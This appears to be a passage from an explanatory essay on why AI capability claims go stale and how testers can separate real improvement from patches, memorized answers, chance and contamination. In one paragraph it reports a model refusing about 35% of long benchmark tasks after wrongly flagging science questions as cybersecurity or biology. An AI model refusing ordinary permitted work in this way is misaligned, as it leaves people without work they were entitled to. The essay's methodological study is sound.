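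Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the trials are out of date because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take so long. They found that 62% of trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, and that among studies of current families, trials were no further behind than other papers. These findings don't establish their conclusion, because a team that started a trial of GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to finish would also be counted in that 62%. The comparison among current families includes only 22 trials, and half of all the trials don't specify the version they used.

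In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 studies by hand, on subjects including medicine, education and coding. The newest model tested was a median of 395 days old in the journal articles and 56 days old in the preprints. One paper appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families had a newer member by publication, yet only three teams had clearly rerun any tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of topics, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

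*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the gap in capability instead of time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers, the best model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. So the typical team was already using a weaker model than the best available when it ran its tests, before any publication delay.

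The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication unless the paper gave a date. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap shrank to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers that gave a date it was 3.52. The gap grew from year to year under every assumption they tried, so that finding is more reliable than the 10.45-point figure.

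Testing an old model isn't a problem if readers know which model it was, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that this has become more common. They also expected papers reporting that AI can't do something to have tested weaker models than papers reporting that it can, but found no significant difference.

### How quickly a "cannot do" claim can fail

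On 10 August 2024 legoktm published ChatGPT's wrong count of the r's in "strawberry", and on 12 September o1-preview got it right. A claim that the best chatbots couldn't count the r's therefore stayed true for 33 days, while a journal article would probably have taken several months to appear. A claim about GPT-4o would have stayed true longer, since it was still getting the count wrong two weeks after o1 came out. When Marcus published his 2025 list of ChatGPT's mistakes, it was already out of date as a claim about the best AI available, because o1 made none of them.

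Scores can change just as much. Iacono notes that OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 74.9% for GPT-5. The two tests used different tools and prompts, and contamination may also have contributed, so the increase may not all reflect skill. Even so, a 2024 claim that AI fails most of these programming tasks would have needed correcting by August 2025.

Claims that a model can do something expire too. In March 2023, GPT-4 could usually identify primes if asked to think step by step, but three months later this was no longer true of the new version given the same prompt.

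### Which claims last?

Iacono contrasts two ways of reporting one result. "Large language models achieve 68%" can become false with the next release, while "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if it was true at the time. The dated version is narrower, and people outside the company may be unable to check it once the developer retires the model, but it won't mislead someone who reads it in 2030.

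The setup matters as much as the model's name. A claim about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code should give the reasoning effort, since the default changed twice in two months. It should also give the test date, because a bug in the serving software doesn't change the snapshot's name. Gringras and Salahshoor could find a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read. For most of the others, readers can't tell whether the tests ran during the weeks when a bug in Anthropic's servers was putting Thai characters into English answers.

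Explanations of how a failure happens often outlast the failure itself. Most models can now count the r's in "strawberry", but the fact that they read tokens rather than letters still helps explain why odd spellings cause trouble. But in March 2023, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on primes by 24 percentage points, and in June it raised it by only 0.1, so a general rule that this prompt helps GPT-4 with math would have been out of date within three months.

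Findings about people probably go out of date most slowly. Iacono expects studies of trust, learning and work habits to stay useful longer than rankings of models, although he hasn't tested this. For example, the finding that people prefer assistants that agree with them doesn't depend much on which assistant the researchers used.

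## How can outsiders tell a real gain from a patch?

A claim about how a chatbot answered on a given date stays true, but comparing two such claims can mislead. Suppose a chatbot got the car wash question wrong in March and right in June. An outsider with only those two answers can explain the change in at least six ways. The model may have become better at noticing what an errand requires, or it may have memorized the answer from posts about the failure. The developer may have added a line to the system prompt, or started sending such questions to a tool or a stronger model. The model's default answer may have changed from walking to driving, whatever the errand. Or nothing changed, and a chatbot that gets the question right some of the time happened to get it wrong in March and right in June.

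Further tests can separate these explanations because each predicts a different set of results. In the table, "fresh variants" are new, unpublished questions of the same type. The "bare API" is the model without the app's instructions or tools, and "passes" means passing most of the time over many runs.

| Explanation | Fresh variants | Minimal pairs | Bare API | App with tools switched off | March snapshot, tested again in June |
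|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better skill | Passes more than before | Right on both versions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Memorized answer | No better than before | Wrong when the edit reverses the answer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| System prompt | Depends how broad the instruction is | Depends on the instruction | Fails | Passes | Fails, as the new model does in the API |
| Tool or router | Passes if the tool or stronger model covers them | Same | Fails | Fails if a tool was responsible, passes if a router was | Fails, as the new model does in the API |
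| Chance | No change | No change | Passes as often as the app | No change | Passes as often as the new model |
| Changed default answer | Passes if the same answer is right | Wrong when the edit reverses the answer | Passes | Passes | Fails, but gets the reversed version right |

No single column is enough to identify the explanation. Minimal pairs don't separate a memorized answer from a changed default, but a different errand with the same right answer, such as the trip to the gas station, does. If a fault in the company's serving software caused the failure in March, it would look like chance, because the old snapshot would now pass too. More than one explanation can also be true. If a new model was trained on the published answer and also improved a little, its score on variants should rise much less than its score on the famous question.

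### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a tester asked a chatbot the famous question 20 times in March, and it failed every time. In June it passed all 20 times. The tester also wrote 50 new variants and asked each version every variant once. The March version passed 20 and the June version passed 22.

Luck doesn't explain the change on the famous question. If the two versions were equally good at answering it, the chance that all 20 successes in the 40 runs would come from the June runs is about one in 138 billion.

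But 20 passes out of 20 don't show that the chatbot never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, it gets through 20 independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this limit.

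The chatbot gained 4 percentage points on the variants. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two rates is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50), or about 19 points, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 23.

The data therefore rule out the developer's most favorable explanation, that the June version handles the whole type of question as well as the famous one. At 86%, the lowest success rate compatible with its perfect score on the famous question, it would have passed about 43 of the 50 variants, and a score of 22 would be almost impossible. The data don't rule out a modest improvement in skill, and they can't show whether the rest of the jump came from a memorized answer, the system prompt or a router. To find out, the tester has to return to the other columns of the table.

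Detecting a modest improvement takes many more questions. The tester would need about 390 variants for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 40% to 50%. Putting the same variants to both versions usually helps, because the tester can then ignore the ones whose result didn't change. In Santillana's tool-use study, for example, the repaired model beat the smaller one by about 11 points on 238 new prompts, and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.004. Pairing wouldn't be enough in the invented example, though. Even if the June version passed everything the March version had passed plus two more, luck alone would make both changes gains one time in four.

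### Repeating a question and asking a new one

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Asking the car wash question 20 times measures benchmark accuracy on a single question, and asking it more times would still not measure generalized accuracy.

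NIST illustrates the difference with two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, models tended to give consistent results when repeating a question, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about whether an argument is valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent. Extra questions are therefore more useful for the table problems, and extra repeats for the validity problems.

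Individual answers can change a lot between runs while the total hardly moves. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on a first run and 8 of the same 18 on a second. Its verdict was the same on only 11, with four problems going from pass to fail and three from fail to pass, even though the model had not changed. Someone who posted only the three new passes could have presented them as repairs.

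After every release, thousands of people retry old failures and share the ones that changed. A good defense against mistaking chance variation for a real change is to compare the old version with itself first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model, and sets in advance how large a change counts as negligible. It also treats all paraphrases of one question as a single group because they aren't independent, so 50 rewordings of the car wash question provide much less evidence than 50 separate questions.

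The paper cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the real uncertainty is about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a published comparison of nine models on a general knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) concludes that anyone claiming one model outranks another needs to correct for the number of models compared.

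### Private test questions

Evaluators can stop a model from memorizing a test by not publishing it. ARC Prize divides its ARC-AGI tasks into three tiers: public tasks that anyone can download, semi-private tasks used to score commercial models, and private tasks shared with only a few trusted parties. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so it requires each company to agree not to retain them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this still carries some risk of leakage.

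The ARC Prize Foundation watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks, according to *ARC Prize Verified*. Models can train on the public tasks, so they should score higher on them, and if the gap narrows over time the semi-private tasks may have leaked. When the foundation checks outside submissions, it accepts a score only if the two results differ by no more than 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

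The 3-point limit is too strict for a test this small. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public tasks, which its developers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. They took the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The gap is slightly over 3 points, but with 120 tasks in each set, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

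Private tests also depend on the companies' cooperation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention. ARC Prize has since listed a score for Fable 5.2, so the two presumably found an arrangement. Testers can also keep the questions away from the companies altogether. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment (NIST, 2026), but it is at an early stage and developers volunteer for it.

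Outsiders can't inspect secret questions, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed that even a respected test can contain many flawed ones. Testers can partly address this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. They can then release the questions years later and prove that they are the originals. Li and colleagues recorded hashes of their minimal pairs before any model answered them.

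### New questions from templates

Testers can also generate new questions each time. In a well-known early example, GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned grade-school math word problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers. In their results, published in 2024, models' scores varied between versions of the same problem and tended to drop when the numbers changed, whereas a reliable solver would do equally well on every version.

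Later tests change more than the numbers in a problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) builds pairs of problems that describe the same situation but ask for different quantities, so an answer memorized for one is wrong for the other. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and tells the model the new rules. Even the larger models tested, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, used ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, and weaker models kept doing so after seeing many examples.

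The weakness of templates is that developers can generate questions from them too. A model that has practiced on 100,000 problems from one template will do well on the next 100, and will have learned something, but perhaps only that template. When a test changes the rules, a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic may have a strong habit, so its mistake is little evidence of how well it does ordinary arithmetic.

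Questions written after one model's training cutoff may still appear in the training data of later models. For example, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the games. The researchers removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from what the models received. They concede that a model might still recognize a game by how it looks or behaves, and they claim only that models have saturated the public set.

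### Dated public runs

Because companies can change a system without announcing it, some researchers run the same test every day and publish the results. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on about 100 short tasks, including identifying birds, reading transit maps and decoding ciphers. The models get no tools and one attempt, and a full run costs less than $50. In contrast, companies' model cards usually report results only from around the release date.

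A July 2026 trial of a daily test suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol's performance may have fallen within days. On 29 July, the day after the trial ended, OpenAI announced changes to the model on X. If the two are connected, the test detected the effect of the changes before OpenAI announced them.

The main results, from 17 to 31 August, are less informative. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues stress that the models' rankings changed from day to day and suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, and with one attempt per task, chance alone would make two models this close switch ranks. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the text tasks, about a third of the total, so each lucky or unlucky answer moved their scores more. Several attempts per task on the same day would show how much of the variation is noise. The questions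 are unpublished, but the researchers repeatedly send them to the companies' servers, so they may not stay secret.

A cheaper method detects changes without asking real questions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers collect ten sets at one time and ten at another, average the value for each token, and measure how far the averages have moved. They then randomly divide the 20 sets into two new groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

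The method could detect a single step of extra training on small open models, and checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, and two providers would not give details. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned the probabilities the method needs. The method also can't distinguish a patch from new hardware, but testers can use it to decide when to rerun the real questions.

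*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on two sets of real questions, a fixed set to catch old failures that return and a fresh set. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This measure would miss the car wash patch, because "walk" and "drive" are both answers, and *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that businesses that build on these models should do such testing themselves, since the developer can't know what each business relies on.

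### Underestimating and overestimating

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, by prompting, tools or repeated attempts, to get a model's best performance. Without enough of it, a model may fail only because the tester asked badly. In Jo's 2026 follow-up study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always passed the car wash question with the short prompt and usually failed it inside the long one. A tester who had only the long prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Even the short prompt didn't test the model at full strength, because Jo set the temperature, which controls randomness, and in the API this switched off extended thinking. Jo also cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that small changes in formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

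Safeguards can cause the same error. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response, so anyone who read only the responses would have scored the two models' combined work as Fable's. The evaluators noticed the switch and reported separate results for the tasks Fable did alone.

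Contamination causes the opposite error. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model from Alibaba, on a public set of 500 math problems. The model averaged 68.5% when given the whole problem, and 57.3%, 45.5% and 31.0% when given only shorter and shorter openings. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, it got four right no matter how much of the text was cut. An opening may occasionally contain enough to work out the answer, but not this often. Other researchers had used such problems as evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but for these models the gains may partly be recall.

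The two errors can add up. If a tester uses a careless prompt in March, and by June the question has been widely discussed online, the March score is too low and the June score too high, so the gain looks larger than it is. Giving both versions the same prompts, tools and number of attempts removes part of the problem. The comparison can still favor one version, because prompts that suit an old model may not suit a new one, so a careful tester tries several prompts on each and reports them all.

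### What only developers know

Outsiders can't answer some questions about patches. Only the developer can search its training data for the car wash question, count the examples that contractors wrote about it, and say when a router began to treat it differently. A correct answer to an unpublished minimal pair is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how the model got that skill.

Developers currently disclose only parts of this. Anthropic publishes its core chat prompts, and OpenAI has explained particular incidents such as the goblins, but neither company routinely says which known failures a new version targeted, or how.

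Recent laws require AI developers to publish more, but the documents wouldn't settle a dispute over a patch. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers the main sources of data, so 50 training examples about car washes would be far too few to appear. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report, mainly about intended uses and severe risks, when they release a new or substantially changed model.

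An auditor with access to the company's records could do better without publishing any training data. The auditor would only need to report how many post-training examples closely match a given question, when the company added them, and whether the app's prompt or router mentions the topic. Neither law requires such a public report.

### What a capability claim should include

There is no settled format for such claims. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". For claims about publicized failures, a short list would cover most of the problems described above:

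1. **Version and date.** Give the exact snapshot, or the app and subscription plan, along with the date and reasoning level. The cost matters as well. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per task and 88% at about $20,000, while the o3-medium that customers could later use scored 53%.
2. **Setup.** State the system prompt, the tools and the harness, and check that the named model wrote every reply.
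3. **Questions.** Say when each question first became public, and include fresh variants and minimal pairs. Report how many questions the tester discarded and why.
4. **Runs.** Give the number of runs per question, the number of passes and a margin of error. Test the older version on the same questions if it is still available.
5. **Effort.** Describe what the tester tried in order to get a better result, and whether both versions got the same help.
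6. **Scope.** Say whether the claim covers only these questions or the whole type.

Using the invented numbers from earlier, a claim that meets this standard might read: "On 12 June, the June snapshot passed the public car wash question in 20 of 20 runs, through the API at default reasoning, with no system prompt or tools. The March snapshot had passed 0 of 20. On 50 unpublished variants, asked once each, the June snapshot passed 22 and the March snapshot passed 20, a difference well within chance. We tried one prompt and no minimal pairs, so we make no claim about errands in general."
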